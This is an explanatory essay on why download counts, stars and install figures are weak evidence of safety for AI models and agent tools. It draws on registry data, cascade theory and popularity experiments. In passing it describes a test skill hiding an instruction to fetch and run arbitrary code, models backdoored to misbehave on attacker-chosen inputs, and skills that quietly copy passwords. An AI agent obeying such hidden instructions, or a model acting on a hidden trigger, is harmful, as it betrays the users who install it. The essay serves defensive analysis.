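# Why adoption and popularity signals fail as proxies for AI model and tool safety

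## What download counts, stars and leaderboard ranks record

Websites that distribute AI models or tools for AI agents show how often people have downloaded or installed each item, how many have starred or liked it, and where it ranks. Developers use these popularity signals to choose among thousands of similar items, and some AI agents use them to choose their own tools. Both may treat popularity as a sign of safety.

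In 2026, ClawHub, a public catalogue of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, carried two nearly identical packages that help an agent find and install further add-ons. *Find Skill* had 21,906 downloads and 21 stars, while *Find Skills*, from another uploader, had 126 downloads and no stars. Both repeat, with small differences, instructions published by the web-hosting company Vercel, and both contain the same risky command, which installs further packages across the user's whole account and skips the confirmation prompt. A developer choosing by downloads or stars would take *Find Skill*. ClawHub's automatic security scan passed that package but flagged the copy with 126 downloads as suspicious, mainly because of such installations. The scan report also advised users to check how many installs and stars a source had before installing anything.

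Vercel's original is far better known. Claude Marketplaces' *Find Skills* lists it with 4.1 million installs. Under a heading about verifying quality, Vercel tells the agent to prefer packages with at least 1,000 installs, to be cautious with anything under 100, and to be sceptical of packages whose GitHub repositories have fewer than 100 stars. It also tells the agent to trust official sources, such as Anthropic and Microsoft, over unknown authors. It is hard to say how many agents now work under these rules, because install counts don't measure the number of users.

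### Models, agent tools and three meanings of safety

A model hub is a site where anyone can publish and download model files. The largest, Hugging Face, had about 2.67 million public model repositories in February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Many hold open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Users can train these models further on new data and publish the results, called fine-tunes, on the same hub.

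Agents need tools as well as models. An agent skill, like the two packages on ClawHub, is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An agent can use such a server to send an email or move money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes the protocol as the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Users install skills, servers and ordinary software packages from public catalogues called registries: ClawHub for skills, Open VSX for code-editor extensions, npm for JavaScript packages and PyPI for Python packages.

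Safety can mean three things for these items. The simplest is the absence of malicious code, meaning code written to harm the user. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes a malicious skill that Vercel built to test its own defences. The skill contained a hidden instruction to run a helper script, which then fetched and executed arbitrary code. Safety can also mean the absence of security flaws, which an honest author may leave by mistake and an outsider may later exploit. For a model, it can mean the absence of harmful behaviour, such as giving dangerous help or deceiving the user.

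A model or tool can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another. A model file may contain no executable code and still hold a model that works well on ordinary tests but badly on inputs an attacker has chosen. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on such models and on a technique that hides the bytes of a malicious program among a model's parameters. A clean malware scan is little evidence of how a model will behave, and a well-behaved model can come in a file that runs hostile code when it loads.

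### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says that the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain "query files". It does not count every file because a model repository may hold dozens. By default, the query files are config.json and three other small configuration files, but some software libraries set their own. For the nemo library, every file with the extension .nemo counts. Every GGUF file also counts. Publishers often offer the same model in several sizes in the GGUF format, so a user who copies a whole repository of GGUF files adds several downloads at once.

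Every GET or HEAD request for a query file adds one to the download count. A GET request fetches the file, while a HEAD request fetches only information about it, for instance to check whether a copy on the user's disk is still current. A program can therefore raise the count without fetching any of the model's parameters, and a server that contacts the hub each time it restarts can raise it many times a day for one user.

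Hugging Face users have questioned its download counts. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that real downloads of a model did not raise its count, but downloads of an unrelated dummy config.yaml did. In an older thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why an unused private model already had about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face employee replied that the site's own inference service, which loads models so that visitors can try them, was raising the count. In *Report*, llama-anon asked whether the counter was at fault when one audio model reached 758 million downloads in a month.

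Hugging Face's "downloads" figure for a model covers only the last 30 days, according to a reply in *Model download statistics*, so it can fall as well as rise. It is also "not deduplicated by user", according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Hugging Face sells logs that would let someone estimate the number of distinct users, but only as an add-on to its Enterprise Plus plan and only to publishers for their own repositories, so a person choosing a model has no access to them. For datasets, Hugging Face counts all the files that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Some grouping by user is therefore evidently practical, but Hugging Face does not apply it to model downloads.

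Hugging Face reports an all-time total in a separate field. A true running total cannot fall, but in June 2026 users saw this one shrink for multiple models. A developer who recorded the totals daily posted them in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Qwen3.5-4B fell 8.6%, from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10.4%. Hugging Face's staff called it a known issue and said the team was working on it, but gave no cause. Another participant listed possible explanations, including the removal of automated traffic and a change in the rules on query files, and said only Hugging Face could distinguish between them.

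These rules help explain some odd results at the top of the table. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, took a snapshot of text-generation models on 30 September 2025. The most downloaded was GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 11.6 million downloads in 30 days. Meta's OPT-125M was second, with 8.1 million downloads but only 218 likes. Sayed and Schuldt point out that small models take few resources to try. Automated tests that load a tiny model just to check that a program runs would produce the same pattern, and the public figures don't separate those downloads from downloads by people trying the models.

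### Likes, stars, installs and votes

A logged-in user can like a Hugging Face repository with one click, and likes accumulate without a time limit. Of the 967,002 repositories that met Wu and colleagues' age and size requirements, only 66,909 had two or more likes. Hugging Face also lets users sort models by a trending score, which is separate from the download and like totals. Users can likewise star a GitHub code repository with one click, without ever having run the code.

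Downloads on npm and PyPI record requests for package files, many from machines that automatically rebuild and test software. pepy.tech's *huggingface-hub* page listed 256.2 million downloads of that Python package over 30 days in May 2026, including those from automated builds. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, used npm and PyPI downloads to approximate the use of 3,854 MCP servers, and noted that the data do not show whether an agent ever calls a tool after the download. Counting rules can also change retroactively. In a support thread, *I have found that the download volume of plugins is decreasing*, a developer of a plugin for JetBrains code editors asked why 30,000 downloads had become 10,000. JetBrains had recalculated the count after an error in how it handled repeat downloads.

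Skill registries count installs in different ways. skills.sh, Vercel's directory of agent skills, ranks them by anonymous reports from the program that installs them. It removes duplicates within each hour using a fingerprint that, according to skills.sh's *Privacy*, it discards after the hourly count, so the same user can presumably add another install later in the day. ClawHub is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, its all-time figure is the number of distinct logged-in users who have installed a skill from the command line, excluding anyone who has switched reporting off. Uninstalling a skill does not lower the figure, so a user who deletes a skill after finding something alarming in it still adds to its popularity.

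A package can look popular or unpopular depending on which counter a reader checks. The ClawHub package with 21,906 downloads had 21 stars and 709 all-time installs, 215 of which ClawHub listed as current.

Leaderboards often rank models by people's votes on single answers. On LMArena, visitors type a prompt, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site then converts the votes into a ranking.

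People can also deliberately inflate all of these figures, and Vercel saw attempts within days of launching its leaderboard. But even when nobody manipulates a count, it differs from the number of satisfied users.

### What goes with a high count on Hugging Face

The most detailed analysis of popular models comes from Wu and colleagues, who began with every public repository on 28 February 2026. They excluded models that were less than about six months old, were smaller than 300 MiB or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. Downloads and likes agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. Two people who sort the same hub by different popularity signals will often choose different models.

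To find what distinguishes the top 10% of models from the bottom 80%, the researchers then recorded 31 features of each model's repository, including the length of the model card (the page on which a publisher describes a model), the number of code examples and links, the number of files and the total size. Popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 when ranked by downloads. A classifier trained on these features reached an AUC of 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. An AUC of 0.861 means the classifier scores a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Card length mattered most to the classifier, since shuffling it among the models reduced accuracy more than shuffling any other feature.

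At its normal setting, the classifier picked out only 44% of the models with high downloads, and it did worse when the researchers trained it on one type of publisher and tested it on another. It still sorted popular from unpopular models fairly well using features of the model card and files, which the publisher writes and arranges. None of the 31 features records a malware scan, a known security flaw or a test of the model's behaviour.

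This does not show that popularity and safety are unrelated. Publishers who write thorough cards may also test thoroughly, but the study measured no safety outcomes, so it cannot confirm or refute this. The study also does not show that longer cards bring more downloads, because the data are observational. A popular model gives its publisher a reason to improve the card, and a famous laboratory may have both long cards and many users without one causing the other. The researchers reran the analysis without the 1% most downloaded models, in case automated traffic had distorted it, and the main findings held. This addresses extreme cases, but not automated requests spread across the other 99%.

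Popularity can be a poor guide even to how well a model does its job, the quality one would most expect users to notice. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared classifiers that judge the sentiment of a text. On one of the tests, a model that ranked 12th by downloads ranked 266th by F1 score, a common measure of accuracy.

### How people read the numbers

Researchers and developers still take these counts as evidence of trustworthiness, and several say so explicitly. Sayed and Schuldt write that more downloads more strongly indicate that a model is "widely used and trusted by the community". They add that automated pipelines and repeated pulls can inflate the number, and advise readers to consider likes and benchmark results too. Their method for choosing a model still treats community votes as a sign of trust, and GitHub stars as an informal sign that a project is active and well maintained.

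*Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2025) makes the inference from downloads to safety explicit. It describes a tool for the programming language Rust, designed to compute how much a developer must take on faith before concluding that a package is safe. The tool gives each assumption a weight and looks for the set with the lowest total from which safety follows logically. In the paper's worked example, assuming outright that the package is safe has a weight of 100. Assuming that it has many downloads (30) and that a package with many downloads is safe (20) totals 50. Trusting the package's author and the author of its one dependency totals 45, so the tool selects those assumptions instead. In another scenario, it marks the same package as safe because of its downloads. Hassnain and colleagues drew the assumptions from earlier research on how developers reason, and they state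 that the assumptions need not be true.

Interviews suggest the same, though Jiang and colleagues spoke to only 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face, recruited from among the site's most prolific contributors. Most build on an existing model, and they commonly pick one from a leading technology company such as Google or Meta because they consider its training data clean and the model easy to adapt. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a literature review, reports a stronger claim from interviews, that popularity affects the choice of a model more than maintenance and quality do. The review's own measurements found that popular models have more descendants (models built from them). This is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, since everyone who builds on a model has to download it first, which raises its download count.

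For ordinary software packages, *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) reports that developers take frequent use as a sign of stability and community endorsement, and that they can lose much of their trust in even a popular library when a security flaw becomes public. *Beyond Stars* (2026) says developers choose packages by stars, downloads and recent activity, but objects that stars and downloads are easy to fake. Academics also rely on download counts. To build a test set of "well-maintained and widely adopted models", *PTMPicker* (2025) kept only models with at least 2,000 downloads in the previous month, which reduced 253,561 documented models to 5,069.

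The layout of the sites encourages people to choose by popularity. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads, likes and trending status. skills.sh ranks its whole directory by installs, while stating that it cannot guarantee the quality or security of every skill. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), however, manipulated the counts of real packages and found no detectable effect on what people installed.

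### The case for trusting popular tools

There is a reasonable argument for preferring popular tools. The more people use a tool, the more chances there are for somebody to find its faults. Suppose that each user has the same small probability *p* of noticing and reporting a given fault, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* users reports it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance that somebody reports the fault is about 1% for a tool with 126 users and about 89% for a tool with 21,906 users. On these assumptions, it is sensible for a developer to prefer the popular tool.

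However, *n* in the formula should be the number of people who downloaded the package, not the number of download requests. ClawHub recorded 709 installs by distinct users for the package with 21,906 downloads. With *n* at 709, the chance of exposure drops from 89% to 7%. The real number of users is probably between 709 and 21,906, because ClawHub does not count installs by people who are logged out or have turned reporting off. The public page does not provide enough information to narrow that range.

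The value of *p* also depends on the fault. Users notice a crash, but few would notice a skill that quietly copies a password, and hardly anyone would notice a model that misbehaves only on inputs known to an attacker. Having more users therefore does little to expose faults of this kind. A discovery also helps the next person choosing a model or tool only if they learn of it. They may learn of it through a public warning or a removal from the registry, but the discovery will not lower ClawHub's all-time install count.

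There is some evidence that popularity helps get security flaws fixed. *DCI* (2026), which proposes a trust score for software packages, cites a finding that popular packages address vulnerabilities 32% faster. This is plausible, since popular projects tend to have more maintainers and more people who complain. However, the finding concerns honest authors who fix their mistakes and does not cover malicious code or the behaviour of models.

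Wu and colleagues found that models with high downloads were somewhat more likely to store their parameters in SafeTensors, a file format designed to prevent hidden code from running when someone loads a model. The association was weak (0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1), and it was weaker still for likes.

Sayed and Schuldt found that leading organisations dominate the lists of most downloaded and most liked models. These organisations have reputations to lose if they ship a harmful file, so a user who picks the top item will often get it from a publisher with reason to be careful. But the protection comes from the publisher's identity, which the count indicates only roughly. On ClawHub, the 21,906 downloads were of an individual's copy of Vercel's instructions, which Vercel's reputation did not back.

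## Theory: how copying earlier adopters can spread a bad choice

The argument that a popular tool's many users will find its faults assumes that those users judge it independently. If most of them installed it because others had, thousands of users may represent only two or three independent judgements.

Two economics papers from 1992 explain how this can happen even when everybody reasons correctly. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) starts with two restaurants, A and B, and 100 people who arrive one at a time. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Suppose that 99 signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person has a signal favouring B but infers that the first person's signal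 favoured A. The two signals cancel out, leaving the 51% chance that A is better, so the second person also goes to A. The second person would have chosen A whatever their own signal was, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better.

Banerjee calls the harm that the second person does to everyone behind him a "herd externality". If he had followed his own signal, the third person would have learned from it and chosen B, and so would the rest. Banerjee's formal model has a range of options, only one of which is right, and some people have no signal at all. In that model, the chance that nobody picks the right option stays above zero however many people take part. If they chose without watching each other, somebody in a large enough group would almost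 certainly find it.

### Two adoptions are enough

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a model that fits the choice of whether to install a tool. The tool is good or bad with equal probability. People decide in a fixed order whether to adopt it, and each sees every earlier decision but not the reasons for it. Each also has an independent private signal that is correct with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

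Let *p* be 0.7, and call the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is good and declines if it is bad. Bob can work out her signal from her choice. If Ann adopted, Bob also adopts when his own signal is good. When his signal is bad, it cancels hers and he flips the coin.

Suppose both adopt. Carol knows that Ann had a good signal and that Bob probably did, though he may have flipped a coin. If the tool is good, the probability of two adoptions is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595. If the tool is bad, the probability is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195. The two adoptions therefore put the odds at about 3 to 1 that the tool is good. A bad private signal would divide Carol's odds by 7/3, which still leaves about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance that the tool is good. So Carol adopts even if her own signal is bad. Everyone after her knows this, so they learn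 nothing from her choice and face the same decision she did.

This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices. Two refusals at the start produce a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Ann and Bob make different choices, their choices cancel out and Carol is in the same position Ann was. A cascade therefore begins as soon as one choice is ahead by two.

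After two people, the chances are 59.5% that a cascade on the right choice has started, 19.5% that a cascade on the wrong choice has started, and 21% that neither has. Each further pair of people who start level faces the same odds, so after ten people the chance of no cascade is about 0.04%. In the limit, the probability of a wrong cascade is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* at 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 25%, compared with 75% for a right one. About one in four bad tools is therefore adopted by everyone after the first few people.

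A person who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching any number of predecessors adds only five percentage points. If people could see each other's signals, a majority vote of 21 people would be right about 97% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the theory by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), shows that watching choices delivers less than half of the improvement that seeing the signals would bring, however accurate the signals are.

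A long cascade is no more reliable than a short one. The chance that the tool is good is 75% when the cascade starts, and it is still 75% after 20,000 more adoptions. Someone who treated 20 adoptions in a row as 20 independent judgements would put the odds that the tool is good at about 23 million to 1, when they are actually about 3 to 1. The outcome also depends on the order in which signals arrive. Two good signals followed by two bad ones can lead everybody to adopt, while the same four signals in reverse can lead everybody to decline.

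Having a better-informed person choose first can make the crowd less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Bob defers to her, and so does everybody after him. The crowd is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%, because everyone follows Ann's signal and ignores their own. Something similar may happen when a well-known developer is the first to recommend a tool.

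The model also assumes that getting a private signal takes no effort, but reading a skill's instructions and scripts takes time. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues considers what happens if getting a signal takes even a little effort. Ann may still inspect the skill. Bob won't, because whatever he found, copying Ann would be at least as good as any other choice. Carol understands this and copies Ann too, so however many people adopt the skill, only Ann has inspected it.

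### Planted adoptions

The publisher of a bad tool can start a cascade deliberately by creating two accounts and installing the tool from both before anybody else arrives. The first real user is then in Carol's position. If users assume the installs are genuine, they all adopt the tool regardless of their own signals, and the chance that it spreads to everyone rises from 25% to 100%.

Even one planted adoption raises the chance that a bad tool spreads to everyone from 25% to about 74%. The next person has a 65% chance of adopting it too, either because their own signal is misleadingly good or because they flip a coin. Their adoption starts the cascade. If they reject the tool, the two choices cancel and the process starts again with its usual 25% chance of going wrong.

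People who know about fakes can discount for them. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, gave each arrival a probability ε of being fake, and a fake always appears as an adoption. Everyone in the model knows ε. A refusal must come from a real person, so it keeps its full weight, but an adoption now counts for only a fraction η of a refusal:

η = log[(*p* + (1 − *p*)ε) / (1 − *p*(1 − ε))] / log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

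With *p* at 0.7, an adoption carries 0.80 times as much evidence as a refusal if 10% of arrivals are fake, and 0.32 times as much if half are. People starting from balanced evidence follow two adoptions in a row until the share of fakes reaches about 31%. Above that they need three, and from about 48% they need four.

This discounting means that fakes can make a bad tool less likely to spread. In Poojary and Berry's version, people with balanced evidence follow their own signals instead of flipping a coin, so without fakes a bad tool spreads to everyone only 15.5% of the time. A very small known share of fakes lowers this to about 13.8%, because everybody trusts adoptions slightly less. As the share grows, the figure climbs unevenly to about 37% just below the 31% threshold, then drops to about 21% just above it, when people start to require a third adoption. Even as fakes approach 100% of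 arrivals, the figure approaches only about 34%.

So people who correctly discount a count for fakes are much harder to fool than people who take it at face value. But developers rarely know what share of a count is fake. The fakes in the model also arrive at random, whereas a publisher who buys downloads has good reason to buy them at the start, when two are enough. People in the model can also see refusals, which are never faked, but registries don't publish refusals.

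### Counts that leave out refusals

A download count shows how many people took a tool, but not how many considered it and declined. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck analyse this situation in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, using a model that Guarino and two colleagues published in 2011. In the model, each person sees the number of earlier adoptions but does not know how many people have already declined, or their own place in the queue.

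With *p* at 0.7, a person with a bad signal should ignore it after seeing two adoptions in a group of three, four in a group of ten, or seven in a group of 19. Seven is enough even though it's a minority of 19, because a person who sees seven adoptions can't tell whether the others declined or haven't arrived yet. Cascades of refusals never start in this model. If everyone who saw a count of zero declined, the count would always be zero and give no information, so a person with a good signal who sees zero should adopt.

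The result is a bias towards adoption. In the larger groups, the theory predicts that people adopt almost 60% of the time, although only half of the projects are good. Cavatorta and colleagues' laboratory subjects adopted less often than predicted. According to the 2021 survey, a cascade of adoptions is certain in a large population, whether the thing is good or bad. A high final count then does not distinguish good tools from bad ones, though good ones may reach it sooner.

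If people know roughly how long a tool has been available, they can treat a low adoption count as a sign that others looked at it and declined. Cascades of refusals then become possible again. An adoption count is therefore better evidence when it appears with the publication date.

### How a wrong cascade can end

Economists have also found several ways a crowd can recover from a bad cascade. The simplest is new public information, and a little can be enough because a cascade rests on so little evidence. In the example with *p* at 0.7, one published report against the tool is enough to make the next person consult their own signal again, however many people have already adopted it. This holds even if such reports are right only slightly more than 57% of the time.

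In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such reports help over a queue of 1,000 people, with *p* at 0.75. Without public information, the chance of ending in the right cascade was 81%. It rose to 86% with an average of one extra public signal, and to 98% with ten. If public signals keep arriving, people eventually settle on the right choice. On this reasoning, ten published inspections of a tool would help people choose correctly far more than thousands of further installs would.

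There are two qualifications. First, a weak public signal at the very beginning can do harm by starting a cascade itself. If a registry showed a scan result from the first day, and the scan was slightly more reliable than a user's own judgement, everybody would follow the scan and nobody would learn from anyone else's evidence. Second, real people may not reason like the people in the model. The 2021 survey reviews work in which people mistake copied choices for independent ones. They grow more confident as the herd gets longer and can eventually become so certain of the wrong answer that a single critical report would not change their minds.

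*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) examines what happens when private signals vary in strength. In the basic model, no signal can shift the odds by more than a factor of 7/3, so once public opinion is stronger than that, nobody has reason to dissent. An earlier version (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) states more generally that wrong herds can arise if and only if there is a limit to how strong private signals can be. If there is no limit, someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to go against the crowd, however large it is. Later adopters see this, infer that the dissenter knew something important, and reconsider, so the crowd eventually settles on the right choice.

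Such people exist among users of AI tools. A developer who has watched a skill send passwords to a stranger's server has nearly conclusive evidence, and 20,000 downloads should not change that developer's mind. But the correction Smith and Sørensen describe works only if others see the refusal, and a registry doesn't show when someone decides not to install something. The developer has to publish a report before the refusal can help anyone else.

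The 2021 survey finds that even when signals are strong, a small cost of acquiring them prevents full learning unless there are always some people for whom the cost is close to zero. Learning can be slow even when strong signals are free, because a sufficiently well-informed dissenter may take a long time to appear. Smith and Sørensen (2000) add that when people want different things, their choices may stay permanently divided, and it may be impossible to draw a clear lesson from past choices.

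The most natural objection to cascade theory is that people don't only watch each other choose, but also use the tool, find out whether it works, and tell others. This corrects many errors, but not all. The 2021 survey gives an example with two options, one with a payoff of either 1 or −1 and the other with a payoff of either 2 or −2, where everyone sees the result of any option that is tried. If early evidence favours the smaller option and its payoff turns out to be 1, people may stay with it and never find out that the other's payoff would have been 2. However, nobody in this example keeps using an option that visibly fails.

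### Why crowds learn less about safety than about usefulness

In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where growers began planting hybrid corn. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and between 1945 and 1947 the share of growers using it rose from zero to 60%. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. Anyone who ate it could discover the problem, and growers quickly abandoned it.

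The same paper also discusses smoking, where the crowd learned much more slowly. Smokers knew at once whether they enjoyed a cigarette, but the damage took decades to appear, and a smoker who fell ill could not easily tell why. Even with millions of people smoking, it took published medical research to settle whether cigarettes were harmful.

The benefits of agent tools and models are quick to see, as with corn, while the harms can take much longer to appear, as with cigarettes. A developer who installs a skill for converting documents knows within minutes whether it converts them, but a thief may wait months before using a password that the skill copied.

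Adopting a product sometimes harms people other than the adopter. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention doctors who performed tonsillectomies without a special medical reason, and the patients bore the consequences. Likewise, a company may be pleased with a model that answers its customers well, while the same model gives a stranger dangerous advice. An email tool that leaks its users' messages also harms the people who wrote to them. Adopters who don't bear the harm may keep using a tool even after they learn about the harm.

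The formula shows roughly how much weak evidence matters. Suppose that people's own impressions are right 70% of the time about whether a tool is useful, but only 52% of the time (an invented figure) about whether it is safe. A crowd that copied choices about usefulness would be right 75% of the time, while one that copied choices about safety would be right 52.7% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Yet the two crowds would form almost equally fast, with a 79% chance of a cascade after two people for usefulness and 75% for safety, so nobody could tell from the counts which kind of crowd had produced them.

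This calculation is generous because it assumes that people are trying to judge safety. If they install whatever seems most useful, the adoption count is evidence of safety only to the extent that useful tools are also safer. Useful tools from honest publishers may be safer, since competent developers tend to make tools that are both useful and safe. But an attacker can copy a useful tool and add a few lines of harmful code. The copy works as well as the original, so its users have just as much reason to recommend it.

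### When a high count raises the risk

Whether a high count is reassuring depends on how often harmful tools reach one compared with harmless tools. Suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, 2% of them are harmful, and 5% of the harmless ones reach a high count. All figures in this example are invented. The registry then has 200 harmful tools and 9,800 harmless ones, of which 490 are popular.

If only 1% of the harmful tools become popular, two of the 492 popular tools are harmful. A developer who picks a popular tool then has about a 0.4% chance of getting a harmful one, compared with 2% when picking at random. But if half of the publishers of harmful tools buy a high count, 100 of the 590 popular tools are harmful, and the risk is about 17%.

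| Harmful tools that reach a high count | Likelihood ratio | Popular tools that are harmful | Risk from a popular tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 2 of 492 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1 | 10 of 500 | 2% |
| 20% | 4 | 40 of 530 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 10 | 100 of 590 | 17% |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a high count for a harmful tool divided by the probability of a high count for a harmless one. A high count makes harm less likely if the ratio is below 1, more likely if it is above 1, and no more or less likely if it is exactly 1. The developer sees the same count in every row, so they cannot work out from the count alone which row applies.

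The effect of bought popularity therefore depends on who buys it. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, a theoretical paper about firms that post anonymous praise of their own products, similarly concludes that manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, and less informative if worse firms do. *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006) presents a model in which firms spend more on disguised promotion of their inferior products. Consumers in that model are still right to find online recommendations persuasive, because enough of them are genuine. But both papers are about ordinary firms with products of varying quality. A thief who needs victims quickly may have a stronger motive to buy popularity than a firm with a mediocre product.

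### What a better signal would have to cost

If anyone can buy a high count, what evidence would be harder for a harmful publisher to produce? Spence (1973) answered a similar question about job applicants in *Job Market Signaling*. In that paper, a signal is something a person can choose to acquire and show to others, such as a degree.

In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. A level of education *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than 1 and the more productive workers less than 1, so only the more productive workers do it. The employer can then tell the two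 groups apart, even though the education has taught them nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

By this test, a signal of safety must be harder for a harmful publisher to produce than for an honest one. Downloads that a publisher generates with a script fail the test, because a thief can run the script as easily as a careful developer can. Genuine downloads take effort to earn, and a publisher of useless tools will struggle to get them. But Spence notes that the difficulty of producing a signal can depend on one ability and not on another. Genuine downloads can therefore separate useful tools from useless ones and still fail to separate safe tools from harmful ones, provided that the harm stays hidden.

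A signal also may not deter a harmful publisher even if it costs them more than it costs an honest one. In Spence's model, all workers gain the same amount from the signal, but a thief may gain much more from being trusted than an honest developer does, and the extra cost has to outweigh the extra gain. Suppose that a registry required a $10,000 deposit and kept it if anyone found malicious code in the tool. An honest publisher would expect to get the money back. A thief who hoped to steal $3,000 and expected a 50% chance of discovery would expect to lose $5,000, and would stay away. If the chance were only 2%, the expected loss would be $200, so the theft would be worth attempting even though the deposit would still cost the thief more than the honest publisher.

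## Experiments: whether people and AI agents follow displayed popularity

The cascade model assumes that people consider earlier adoptions when they choose. Ordinary download data can't easily show whether they do, because good tools would attract more users than bad ones even if nobody looked at the counts. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* found that software adoption jumped or dropped when a program's place in the download ranking changed, as the model predicts. But a program may climb a ranking because of a good new version or a favourable article, and either would also bring in users directly. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the displayed count at random without changing the product.

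### Shareware, songs and comments

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 1996, Hanson and Putler inflated the download counts of some shareware programs on a commercial online service. Those programs then attracted more downloads than similar ones whose counts they had not changed.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a much larger experiment, in which 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which all started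 at zero. Since the worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of visitors, the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

The experiment had two versions, each with about 700 people per world and about 1,400 who saw no counts. In the grid version, the songs appeared in a random arrangement for each visitor. In the ranked version, visitors who saw counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

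In all eight worlds of both versions, seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular. It also made success harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no counts. Both effects were stronger in the ranked version, which listed songs by downloads, much as a registry lists tools when a developer sorts it by installs.

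Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. By that measure, better songs did better on average. The best rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible. A high count was therefore some evidence of quality. However, visitors could judge a song by listening to it before downloading it, whereas a skill's safety is much harder to check.

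In a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let a genuine ranking form and then inverted it, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, but the false ranking weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Recovery depended on some visitors playing a song near the bottom of the list and hearing that it was good.

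Even one vote can influence later voters. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment with 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. The researchers gave some randomly chosen comments an artificial upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. An upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. The effect accumulated, and the upvoted comments ended up rated 25% higher on average, according to MIT News.

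Unfair downvotes attracted further downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to add upvotes, which more than offset the damage. A registry that displays only installs or stars shows its users only praise, which readers in the experiment let grow even when it was unearned.

The effect of upvotes also varied by topic. MIT News reported herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The IT result suggests that technically minded readers may be harder to influence, although voting on a comment is a much smaller decision than installing a program.

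The experiments on shareware and comments, and the inverted ranking of songs, displayed false popularity information. True information can also concentrate demand. In a field experiment on a website that lists wedding vendors, *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* found that the most popular vendors became more popular when customers could easily see what earlier visitors had clicked on.

### Bought stars and scripted downloads

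Two experiments on real software packages found no such effect. In May 2023, Lucas Shen and Gaurav Sood bought GitHub stars for an experiment reported in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*. They randomly chose 100 of 622 Python packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April and had public GitHub repositories. They asked people in their network to star all 100, and also bought 50 stars each for 25 of them from an online vendor. By the end of the campaign, the median package given only the network's stars had 19 more stars than the untouched packages, and the median package also given bought stars had 69 more.

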